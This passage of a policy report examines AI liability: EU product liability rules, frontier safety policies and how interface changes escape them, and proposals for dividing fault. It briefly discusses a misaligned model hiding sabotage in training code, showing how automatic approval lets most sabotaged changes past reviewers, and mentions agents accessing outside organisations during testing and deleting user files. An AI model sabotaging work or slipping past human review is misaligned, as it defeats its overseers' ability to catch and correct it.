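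A large developer might get similar protection from its standard terms. A cap of 12 months' fees, like the one in Anthropic's terms, could leave A with much less than €37,800, if national law allowed the cap to apply to this kind of claim.

### Which losses count

The Directive compensates individuals, not companies, and only for certain kinds of harm. These examples assume that a defective product caused the loss.

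| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Medical costs and lost earnings after a poisoning | Yes |
| A medically recognised depressive illness caused by a companion chatbot | Yes |
| Loneliness or attachment without a recognised illness | No |
| Family photos that an AI agent deletes | Yes, if replacing them costs money |
| Business records that an AI agent deletes | No |
| C$650 lost through an airline chatbot's wrong refund advice | No |
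| Rejection by a biased recruitment tool | No, unless it also causes a covered harm |

The new rules remove the old requirement that people bear the first €500 of property damage themselves. The limits on professional use are stricter for data than for other property. If a defective app ruins a laptop that someone uses for both work and leisure, the laptop is covered, but files on it that the owner uses even partly for work are not.

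The exclusion of purely financial loss will matter for AI agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent, and that the Directive makes companies that sell such agents under their own brand liable for injuries but not for lost money. If an approval button hid the size of a payment, a user could therefore lose €10,000 and have no claim under the Directive.

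### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped some people whose losses fall outside product liability. It covered only claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have allowed courts to request evidence from AI providers and to presume causation in certain circumstances.

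The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw its proposal on AI liability, approved the withdrawal in July and published the decision on 6 October. It said it was withdrawing the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and that it would consider a revised proposal or another approach, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The February announcement came shortly after US Vice President JD Vance criticised EU regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that US pressure may have played a part but notes that the proposal was already in trouble.

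Without that law, someone with a purely financial loss must usually rely on a contract or on national fault law. Suppose a tax chatbot displays a guess as a settled rule, and a user who follows it has to pay a €3,000 penalty. In a fault claim, the user would generally have to prove that the company was careless, that they suffered a loss, and that the carelessness caused it. The details vary by country, and some national rules may make proof easier. But the user can't rely on the new Directive's disclosure rule or presumptions, even if the missing evidence is a deleted caveat, as in the foraging case.

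### The dispute over new liability rules

The withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive showed that the technology lobby and consumer advocates were still in conflict, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, argued that the directive would have produced different rules in different countries. Her concern is reasonable, given how far the national drafts of the new product liability rules diverged. But withdrawing the proposal left fault claims to 27 national systems that already differ.

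The European Parliament returned to the question in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, opposed more regulation and said the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the AI Act doesn't provide compensation for people who are injured.

Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, where everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. The comparison is fair, but the new Directive already treats an app that injures someone much as it treats the charger, so her case for another law is stronger where the Directive doesn't apply.

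One such gap is harm during development, which van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed debate to incidents in which AI agents reportedly accessed outside organisations during testing. A manufacturer can avoid liability under the Directive by proving that it had not placed the product on the market or put it into service, so a model still in testing might not be covered.

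Januschewsky, a software developer in Austria who was about to release an app to outside testers, thinks the new liability rules matter more than the AI Act to small businesses that make their own software. Under strict liability, a three-person company could owe an injured customer far more than it has ever earned, even if it had been careful. Without strict liability, the customer might have to bear that loss, despite having no say in the design and no way to see what the screen left out.

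Larger companies may worry more about disclosure. Reed Smith warns its clients that courts could order them to disclose messages with their own in-house lawyers, which many EU countries don't treat as privileged. The risk of disclosure could make staff reluctant to put safety concerns in writing. It could also strengthen a designer's case for keeping a warning on the screen, because a manager who overrules the designer may later have to explain the decision in court.

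## Frontier safety policies: what they say about interfaces

Product liability law compensates people after a product has hurt them. To find some dangers earlier, the largest AI developers also publish frontier safety policies, which set out how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. These policies cover the models behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, but would not cover the foraging app, because its plant-recognition model is not a frontier model.

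A developer can change an AI product a great deal without retraining the model. For example, it could add a warm voice, a memory that lasts between chats, and a setting that approves an agent's actions automatically. Users may then confide in the product more and check it less. Whether the developer must assess the product again depends on what counts as a change under its safety policy.

### The risks each policy covers

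OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Emotional dependence that builds over months would probably not count as immediate or irreversible.

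The first version, from 2023, also tracked persuasion. It defined the highest level of risk as a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, when *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The company planned to deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that society must help deal with persuasion but argues that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook".

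Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that threshold.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), explains how the company meets Californian and EU rules. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Manipulation here means things like influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no risk tiers for it, but sets three for each of the other risks. A chatbot that pleads with one lonely user to stay doesn't resemble the coordinated campaigns OpenAI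 describes.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. One of its thresholds applies to AI systems that are "highly relied on", because Anthropic is concerned that an AI with access to sensitive assets could sabotage important work. The policy does not address overreliance in the sense of users believing wrong answers.

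Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. That version covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm at scale. Overreliance is not one of its risk categories.

Two sets of rules give such policies some legal force. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Signatories must assess the same four risks that OpenAI's governance framework covers, and look for others. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

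SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release weapons of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Manipulation and overreliance alone do not qualify.

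Company policies came before these laws, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the policies as a foundation for them. The laws have since influenced company policies too. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its policy in April 2025, the EU code included manipulation that July, and OpenAI's 2026 governance framework then included manipulation as well.

### Same weights, new interface

The table shows what would prompt a new assessment under each document.

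| Document | What prompts an assessment | If only the interface changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A change in deployment, such as "significant new features", that makes earlier safety reports inapplicable | Yes, if the feature has that effect |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk" | Yes, if a covered risk materially increases |
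| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Release of a "significantly more capable" model, plus a regular report every three to six months | Not until the next regular report |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Unclear |
| EU code of practice | A material change in the model's capabilities, tools, use or integration into AI systems | Yes, if it undermines the case that the risks are acceptable |
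| SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" model | Probably not |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the clearest rule about product features, but it covers only a few risks. A warm voice may be a significant new feature, yet it would hardly change an assessment of whether the model can help someone make a virus. Automatic approval of an agent's actions could matter more, for example if OpenAI's safety report assumed that a person would approve them.

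The clause in OpenAI's governance framework applies only to models covered by the EU AI Act, and it is unclear how far it extends beyond OpenAI's own products. If a start-up built a companion app on an OpenAI model, the app would not be one of "OpenAI's systems", although it might count as a "use" of the model. The EU code refers to AI systems in general, so it covers the start-up's app more clearly.

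It would also be hard to tell whether a new voice had materially increased the risk of manipulation, because OpenAI has no tiers for comparison. Every six months, OpenAI considers whether to update its reports on its most capable models. But it sees no need for an update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, and a new interface may not change them.

Anthropic's policy has no rule about adding a voice, memory or automatic approval. Its regular Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model but address only catastrophic risks. Anthropic promises to keep to the safeguards described in each report, or to track and report noteworthy changes. If a report listed human approval as a safeguard, Anthropic would have to disclose a switch to automatic approval, though perhaps not until the next report, months later.

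Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy also concentrated on the model. From October 2024, Anthropic timed full assessments by fourfold increases in effective computing power or six months of improvements after training. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions between February and May 2026, and a fifth followed in July. The changes after February's rewrite concerned matters such as weapons thresholds, outside review and who sees the full reports.

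The EU code comes closest to covering automatic approval, because it lists the level of human oversight among the possible sources of systemic risk. A developer that removed a human check would have to consider whether its earlier assessment still held. Voice and memory would matter mainly if they made large-scale manipulation easier.

Under SB 53, each developer must explain in its own framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified". The developer must also list the types of output a new model supports in its public report on that model. A model that gains the ability to produce speech might therefore need a new entry. Separate software that reads the model's text aloud probably wouldn't need one, even if users couldn't hear any difference.

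Newer safety proposals also focus on training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds safeguards against misuse and misalignment, both for use inside the company and after release. A product team may be able to add a memory feature without a training run, in which case the proposed documentation requirement would not apply.

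In 2024, when persuasion was still in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tested how GPT-4o's voice affected the political opinions of more than 3,800 people. Conversations with the AI shifted opinions about 65% as much as conversations with a human did. The model itself produced the voice, so this was not purely a test of the interface, but a company could run the same experiment on a voice added by separate software.

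### Where companies do address reliance

Companies deal with reliance mostly outside their frontier safety policies, in documents such as system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks. In its August 2024 card for GPT-4o, OpenAI reported that some early testers used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together". It also warned that a system that completes tasks and remembers details about users could lead to overreliance and dependence. OpenAI recommended further study but did not set a level of dependence that would delay a release.

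In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models.

The test gives a model difficult conversations with users who seem dependent on it, and automated graders check whether its replies follow OpenAI's guidance. An updated GPT-5 model passed 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. These figures show that retraining can change how a model responds to a dependent user, but they are not failure rates in everyday use, because OpenAI chose hard conversations.

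The test is less informative about the interface. If a model writes the same reply in a text window and in an app with an affectionate voice, the graders will give it the same score. Testing the effect of the voice would require people to use both versions for some time. The four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did this, but people were already using ChatGPT's voices by then. Anthropic's system cards report how often a model flatters users or encourages delusions in simulated conversations, and these measurements have similar limits.

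OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave. The guidelines on suicide that the Raines cite come from an earlier version of the Model Spec. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section telling its models to support users' ties to other people and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution asks Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, a programmer may be happy never to learn how to write the code Claude supplies. Claude can provide emotional support to someone who relies on it, but should also care whether they have other sources of support. This standard is more useful than just discouraging reliance, though it is hard to apply when the user hasn't thought about their reliance.

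### What reaches an outside builder

The Model Spec and the constitution affect other companies' apps only through the model. A start-up that builds on Claude can give it a different name and personality, but the constitution tells Claude not to manipulate users against their interests, whatever the start-up's instructions. Neither document governs what the start-up shows on screen. If Company A had built the foraging app on Claude, it could still have deleted any warning Claude wrote, however good.

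Usage policies bind builders because builders accept them by contract. Anthropic's policy requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI and, for consumer uses such as legal and medical advice, requires a qualified professional to review the output before it reaches the customer. OpenAI's policy prohibits tailored advice that requires a licence unless a suitable professional is involved. A green tick beside a mushroom in an identification app probably falls outside both companies' rules on professional involvement, since identifying mushrooms doesn't require a licence.

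The model developer enforces these policies itself, mainly by monitoring what passes through its model. Its records can show that an app sent a request for instructions on making a weapon, but not that the app cut a sentence from the answer before displaying it.

### Who checks the companies

Under its policy, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, lets staff report breaches anonymously and plans to commission an outside review about once a year. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that Anthropic published a report on time without judging whether its products were safe. Outside experts must also review the reasoning in a Risk Report if the report covers models capable enough to automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information.

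OpenAI reviews its governance framework at least once a year, presents material changes to board members, and "may" seek advice from outside experts. Regulators have stronger powers. The EU's AI Office can investigate developers, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them for breaching the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

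Penalties for breaking the promises in a safety policy are of little use if those promises are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

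The scores measure what companies promised in writing, not how well they behave, and the scoring involved some judgement. The study also predates the 2026 versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which is the study's most relevant finding for interfaces. A company that looked only for risks involving weapons and cyberattacks could easily miss an unexpected effect on users from a new combination of voice and memory.

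Stelling and colleagues also criticise phrases such as "as appropriate", which make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. OpenAI's governance framework uses that phrase in its promise to update a report when a model's risks may no longer be acceptable.

Companies that use AI often say nothing about its risks. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They searched company websites, screened 13,999 results with the help of a language model and kept 539 documents. They checked whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people reviewed the model's classifications. They also invited the companies to correct any errors, but only 16 replied.

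Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risks. The estimate for the largest 1,000 was 62%, plus or minus eight percentage points, which implies about 65% for the other 900.

Overreliance is one of the 24 risks, but five others accounted for more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity.

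In the sample of listed companies that Saeri and colleagues drew in December 2025, companies in the roles that experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. This suggests that responsibility does not reliably lead to disclosure. The sample left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed at the time. Disclosure also doesn't establish whether a risk is being managed, since a company can act without publishing anything or mention a risk and do nothing.

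### The case for covering only catastrophes

Companies have a good reason to leave most interface harm out of their frontier safety policies, which exist to prevent disasters that nobody could put right afterwards. A court that can order Company A to pay a hospital bill could not compensate everyone harmed by an engineered pandemic. A safety team that had to assess every interface change would also have less time to assess the risk of biological weapons. Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face", and leaves other harms to its usage policy and research.

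That is persuasive for the green tick, which can lead to customers being poisoned one at a time and has nothing to do with frontier AI, but less so for automatic approval, because the same setting can contribute to both ordinary and catastrophic harm. It might let an agent delete a small business's customer records, or let a misaligned model inside an AI company hide a flaw in the code used to train its successor, a danger that Anthropic's policy explicitly covers.

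Suppose human reviewers catch 90 of every 100 sabotaged code changes they examine. If the company starts approving 90% of all changes automatically and sends a random 10% to reviewers, they will catch 9 of every 100 sabotaged changes. The number that gets past them rises from 10 to 91, although the model's weights are the same. Automated monitoring might catch many of those 91, but the company would have to test it before relying on it.

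Even a policy limited to catastrophes therefore needs to cover some interface changes. A prompt that people approve without reading has a similar effect, so a safety assessment shouldn't assume that people have reviewed what they approve.

Voice and memory can also serve both purposes. A stored record of someone's fears could help a companion chatbot keep them talking or help a propagandist change their vote. OpenAI argues that for such risks, monitoring after release may be better than testing beforehand. That makes sense for influence operations, since investigators can look for many accounts pushing the same message. But a search for coordinated campaigns won't find a person who is slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot.

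Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that testers can't detect dependence by grading a model's replies before release, because the harm builds up over months. They also object that companies test their systems as if every user were a typical adult. A teenager may find it harder to stop a rewarding conversation, and an older person may find it harder to judge what the system is. Companies could partly address this by running longer trials before release, with different groups of adults and suitable protections for children. Such trials would still miss rare harms unless they were very large.

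The emphasis on single incidents leaves another gap. Suppose a new memory feature contributed to 60 suicides over a year, each after a separate series of conversations. The total would exceed 50, but the developer could argue that these were 60 incidents, none of them catastrophic under SB 53. A regulator might answer that the release of the feature was one incident, but would still have to show that the deaths occurred in one of the ways the law lists. A chatbot's encouragement of vulnerable users would not obviously qualify.

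## Proposals for dividing responsibility

Under comparative fault, a jury must divide fault by percentage in a case involving a model, an interface and a user, and the law offers little guidance on how to do it. Some scholars have suggested methods, while lawmakers and campaigners have focused more on who should be open to lawsuits.

### Hilbert's five layers

Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, published a method for dividing responsibility in the journal PNAS in October 2026. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, he starts from the fact that a machine learning system can't learn until someone gives it an objective, such as predicting the next word. People then choose its training data, instructions and audience. Nobody picks a chatbot's exact words, but Hilbert argues that every reply results from human decisions that a court can trace. He is not a detached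 observer, because he has given expert evidence in lawsuits over social media and AI.

Hilbert sorts these decisions into five layers. The last column applies them to the foraging app.

| Layer | Who decides | What they decide | In the foraging case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors and model developer | What the system learns to aim for | M set out to identify edible plants |
| 1. Training | Model developer | Data, model design and feedback | M's model learned to report its doubts |
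| 2. Deployment | Provider and deployer | System prompt, safeguards, audience and warnings | A hid the warning, and the shop chain offered the app to its customers |
| 3. Use | User | What to ask the system | The customer photographed a plant |
| 4. Care after deployment | User and operator | Whether to notice failures and act on them | The customer ate the plant, and A kept the tick |

To decide attribution, a court would then ask what each party chose and how specifically it intended the result, on a scale from purpose through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. To decide causation, it would ask whether the choice led to the harm, whether that kind of harm was foreseeable and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. It would apportion responsibility according to those two findings. If it couldn't separate the parties' contributions, they would be jointly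 and severally liable.

Company A is most at fault under this method, because its app discarded the warning, the danger was obvious and a safer screen would have cost little. Company M created a risk but disclosed it to A. The shop chain was careless at most, and the customer saw no sign of doubt on the screen. The method is better at ranking the parties than at producing percentages, so a jury couldn't use it to decide whether A's share should be 60% or 80%.

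### Dice and missing memory

Hilbert uses dice to explain how a company can be responsible for an output it did not choose. Someone who makes a die with only one possible result knows what it will show, while the maker of a fair die chooses only the odds. If rolling the same number five times in a row causes damage, the maker can calculate that risk in advance, and a clear warning might shift responsibility to the person who keeps rolling.

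Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which is right for five sixes. The chance of rolling the same number five times, whatever the number, is about 0.08%, or 1 in 1,296. If 100,000 people each rolled the die five times, about 77 would suffer the damage. The maker couldn't know beforehand who they would be but could easily foresee that some people would be affected.

On this view, a language model is like a die with very many sides, and its developer is responsible for how training weighted them. But a warning can fairly shift responsibility to the user only if the user receives it, and the forager never did.

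In one of Hilbert's examples, a user gives a chatbot a prompt about a school shooting, then asks for a map of a particular high school and for local gun shops. The chatbot treats each request separately and flags nothing, because the designer of the chat interface has removed its memory of earlier messages. Hilbert would shift responsibility from the model developer towards that designer, who also released the product without safeguards. The developer might still deserve some blame if the first message alone should have been flagged.

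The Raines make nearly the opposite complaint, that ChatGPT stored too much about their son, so a court can't treat memory in itself as a defect or a safeguard.

### No layer for the interface

Hilbert's scheme puts interface design in layer 2, along with the system prompt, the safeguards and the choice of audience. This grouping often makes no difference, because a court can put the three questions to Company A and the shop chain separately even though both belong to layer 2.

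The order of the layers is a bigger problem. Deployment comes before the user's request, and post-deployment care comes after the output. Company A's display code caused the harm after the model had answered but before the customer saw anything. An investigator who checked A's system prompt, the request and the model's answer in turn could miss the deletion. Adding a separate step for presenting the output would fix this.

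The interface also limits what users can do at layer 4, where Hilbert expects them to stay vigilant. Someone who approves an AI agent's action can check only what the approval prompt shows. Later layers can also affect earlier ones, as when OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on ratings from buttons in ChatGPT. Hilbert accepts that the layers affect one another, but mostly describes earlier ones shaping later ones.

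### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a financial reason to prevent future accidents.

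Suppose the green tick leads to poisonings that cost $200,000 a year. Company A could display the warning for $1,000, the shop chain could train its staff to give the same warning for $40,000, and M could retrain its model for $500,000. Company A should bear the loss because its fix costs the least. Hilbert's method also puts A first.

Hilbert's method and Calabresi's principle disagree when the company that made the most specific choice is not the one with the cheapest precaution. Suppose 500 start-ups build companion apps on one developer's model, each with its own affectionate character. A detector for suicidal messages would cost each start-up $20,000, or $10 million in total, while the developer could build one for all of them for $1 million. If a start-up's character harmed someone, Hilbert's method would place much of the responsibility on the start-up, because it chose the character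 and the audience. Calabresi's principle would place the loss on the developer, unless the start-ups had a cheaper precaution, such as keeping children out.

The victim can also be the cheapest cost avoider. If an AI agent deletes someone's files through a rare error that would cost millions to eliminate, and a $50 backup would have saved them, the principle may leave the loss with their owner. Hilbert would focus more on the company that released an agent with a foreseeable tendency to delete things. But people can't cheaply avoid a danger they don't know about, so a company that hides a risk makes prevention more expensive for its users. The poisoned forager, for example, would have needed to consult an expert about every plant marked with a tick.

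Calabresi's principle requires cost figures that courts rarely have, and companies may exaggerate the cost of a safer design. The principle also gives everyone except the party held liable less reason to be careful. A developer and a builder could in theory correct a court's mistake by agreeing on who should pay, but standard terms such as OpenAI's pass many costs to the business customer, whether or not that customer could have prevented the harm more cheaply.

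### Shifting the burden of proof

Hilbert thinks existing law can handle most cases, but he proposes changes for those where victims struggle to prove who did what. One is a rebuttable presumption of defect. If an AI system caused a foreseeable kind of harm, the court would assume the system was defective unless the company showed that it had taken adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This presumption is broader than the EU's, which depend on specific circumstances such as a refusal to disclose evidence.

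In the foraging case, Company M could rebut the presumption with a record of the warning its model sent. Company A would have no good rebuttal, and deleting its logs wouldn't help, because it would now need evidence to clear itself.

Where several companies contributed to the harm, Hilbert points to US law on toxic waste sites, under which a polluter must prove that its share of the damage is limited. Another option is a common fund like the one for vaccine injuries, which is funded by a tax on each dose. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A fund would get money to victims sooner, but it would do little to make Company A restore the warning unless it charged companies more for riskier products.

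Hilbert would also reduce a model developer's liability when another company removes the model's safeguards. For the most dangerous systems, he wants a specialist agency that could require approval before release, because lawsuits take years.

### How mock jurors divided the fault

Jurors may also blame the AI system, which can't pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign that blame in a preregistered experiment with 199 US adults. Each participant read two of four short stories about accidental harm involving generative AI and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again.

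Among the 190 participants who passed the reading checks for both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. One participant assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the same participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, so the company's share fell even though there was one fewer party to blame. If the victim had lost $100,000 and each defendant owed only its own share, the company would pay $30,000 under the second division. It would pay $55,000 if it instead kept its 40% from the first division and took on the AI's 15%.

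Participants blamed the AI in 97 verdicts, and in 71 of these (73%) at least part of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user. That figure assumes the company should absorb the AI's whole share. US courts commonly divide the share of someone who can't pay among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. By that standard, the victim or user received more than their proportional share in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%), which is the fairer estimate of how often they were blamed too much.

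In one story, the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups before an AI agent deleted the data. Participants assigned the victim 41% of the fault on average, so they didn't leave the whole loss with the victim, who could perhaps have prevented it most easily.

The researchers then taught some participants a rule with a threshold, such as one that makes a company liable for the full award once its fault reaches 51%. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the relevant threshold afterward, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that did not learn such a rule. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51% and justified the change with an assumption not in the story.

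Because such changes were rare, Nguyen and colleagues think lawmakers could safely introduce joint and several liability for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. This would help victims when the user has no money, but it would not restore what victims lose when jurors shift blame from the AI to them.

All the participants had university degrees. They read one-paragraph stories, heard no lawyers and did not deliberate as a group. The experiment also treated the developer and the deployer as one party, on the grounds that companies can settle their shares by contract, so it offers no evidence about how a jury would divide fault between M and A. From January 2027, a Colorado law will require courts to allocate fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions.

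### What experts expect of developers

AI specialists put more responsibility on the companies that train models. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate, from 1 to 5, how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each of 24 risks. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own.

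Developers of general-purpose models received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored similarly, while members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3. The risks included overreliance, in which 111 of the experts claimed expertise. The survey's definition of overreliance was broad enough to cover both emotional dependence on a chatbot and misplaced trust in its answers.

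One expert on overreliance agreed that developers had "primary" responsibility in some sense, but warned that companies licensing their models "can and will ignore even effective mitigations", as Company A did. Another expert, writing about discrimination, compared a general-purpose model to a knife and argued that if the law blamed knife manufacturers more than attackers, manufacturers would sell only blunt knives. The comparison is reasonable for deliberate misuse but less apt for the green tick, because a knife's danger is obvious to anyone buying one.

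These ratings don't translate into shares of compensation, since a developer and a regulator can both score 5. Each rating also combined who ought to act, who is able to act and who contributes to the harm. Model developers may have scored highly because they have the most resources, even where a builder's interface caused the harm. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines deployers as organisations that put AI systems into products or services, so Company A and the shop chain could again fall into one category. The experts chose to take part in a survey about AI risk, so they may have worried about it more than their colleagues did.

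### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act would give people in the United States a federal right to sue when an AI system harms them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. For claims under the bill, that would settle whether an AI system is a product, which the parties in *Garcia* disputed.

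PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* describes different liability rules for developers and deployers. Developers could be liable for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises, and for unreasonably dangerous products even if they had been careful. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. PolicyRisk adds that a breach of safety law would count as a defect and that a court could choose to infer a defect from some incidents. Companies would also find it harder to argue that a danger was obvious to a user under 18.

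The rules that would apply to Company A depend on what counts as the product. LegisTrack's *AI LEAD Act* describes developers as those who design, code or substantially modify an AI product, and deployers as those who use or operate one. If the product is the whole app, A is its developer and could be liable for the tick. If it is M's model, A looks more like a deployer and could argue that it modified nothing because the model's weights were unchanged. Treating the app as the product makes more sense because the customer used the app. The shop chain would probably escape liability on either reading, but the EU would treat it as a manufacturer because its brand is on the app.

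The bill was still with the Senate Judiciary Committee in mid-2026 and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. The committee has moved faster on a narrower measure, a Hawley bill to keep minors off companion chatbots. It unanimously backed that bill in April, although members expected it to struggle to become law (Whitford, 2026, *US Senate AI bill would bar kids, teens from companion chatbot use*).

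Two more proposals came in October. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy that would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents liable for hacking. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

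### A duty of care

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers of chatbots. Companies would have to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test their products for such harm and publish the results. Families could sue companies that failed to meet these requirements. The advocacy group blames many harms on features such as memory and human-like personas, so its proposal would cover more than the model's weights.

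The duty would apply to both companies without dividing responsibility between them. Presumably each would answer for what it controls. A start-up with a companion app could check ages and limit long sessions, while the model's developer could test how the model responds to distressed teenagers. Negligence law might lead to the same result, but usually only after someone has been hurt and a court has found that the company owed a duty.

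Testing before release matters more when the company may not be around to pay damages. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and Disney opened the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million. A family with a new claim could have to compete with other creditors while the technology stays in use under another name.

Senators have used the phrase "duty of care" for something different. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) describes talks about letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, such a law could do little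 for someone harmed by an interface and might remove state protections, such as California's rules for companion chatbots.

### Cost, open models and small builders

More liability could make AI products more expensive and discourage small companies from offering them. Nguyen and colleagues accept that joint and several liability might slow such companies down, but think better safety and insurance would justify the slowdown. They don't estimate the size of either effect. The insurance argument goes back at least to a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, in which the California judge Roger Traynor reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers.

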